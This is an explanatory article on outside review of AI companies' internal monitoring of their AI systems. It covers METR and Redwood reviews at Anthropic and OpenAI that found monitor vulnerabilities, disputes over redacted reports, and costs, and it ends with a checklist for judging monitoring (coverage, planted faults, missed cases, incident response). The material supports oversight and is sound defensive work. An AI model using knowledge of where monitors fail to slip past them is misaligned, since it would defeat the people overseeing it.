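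The largest AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their monitoring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received access to internal models and unpublished information about monitoring from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. METR said one of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers inside access.

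Giving reviewers access doesn't guarantee that the public learns the results. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a review that ended in August 2026. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. According to Diario TI, METR first stated in its notice that all the vulnerabilities had been fixed, then corrected it a week later because one fix was still in progress. Reviewers should therefore return to repeat the tests that the monitor failed.

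Outside reviews are expensive, and few organisations have the skills to do them. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and the AI models that helped with the analysis cost roughly $400,000 to run. Companies also worry that reviewers will take secrets to competitors. A company that chooses when to invite reviewers may do so only when it expects a good result.

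Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access for outside evaluators, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the rest and say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Continuous access suits systems that change every week, but evaluators with this access may grow too close to the people they are checking. Charnock's team therefore suggests that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the findings.

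### A checklist for judging another organisation's monitoring

A customer, insurer or regulator can use this list to decide what to ask for. It builds on five recommendations from GovAI. Four are to report coverage for each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. The fifth is to make the synthetic attacks realistic.

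| Point to check | Evidence to ask for | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A list of all AI systems, checked against bills and credentials, with the share of traffic monitored in each | One overall percentage |
| The monitor's own condition | Results of regular test signals, and a record of the last outage | Nobody can say when it last failed |
| Planted faults | How many faults testers planted, and how many the monitor flagged, people reviewed and reviewers escalated | The monitor's designers wrote all the faults |
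| Past incidents | Replay results for incidents that engineers didn't use to improve the monitor, with the false-positive rate at the same settings | One successful replay |
| Missed cases | The size of the random sample of unflagged sessions, the failures in it, and how many known failures the reviewers recognised | "We found no problems", without a sample size |
| Second source | The number of incidents on each list and on both, and how people came to report them | The second source finds only obvious cases |
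| Response | Full timelines of recent incidents and unannounced drills, including one at night that ended in a real halt | Average times only |
| Independent checking | The reviewers' terms, what the organisation removed from their report, and repeat tests of the fixes | Only the organisation itself has confirmed the fixes |
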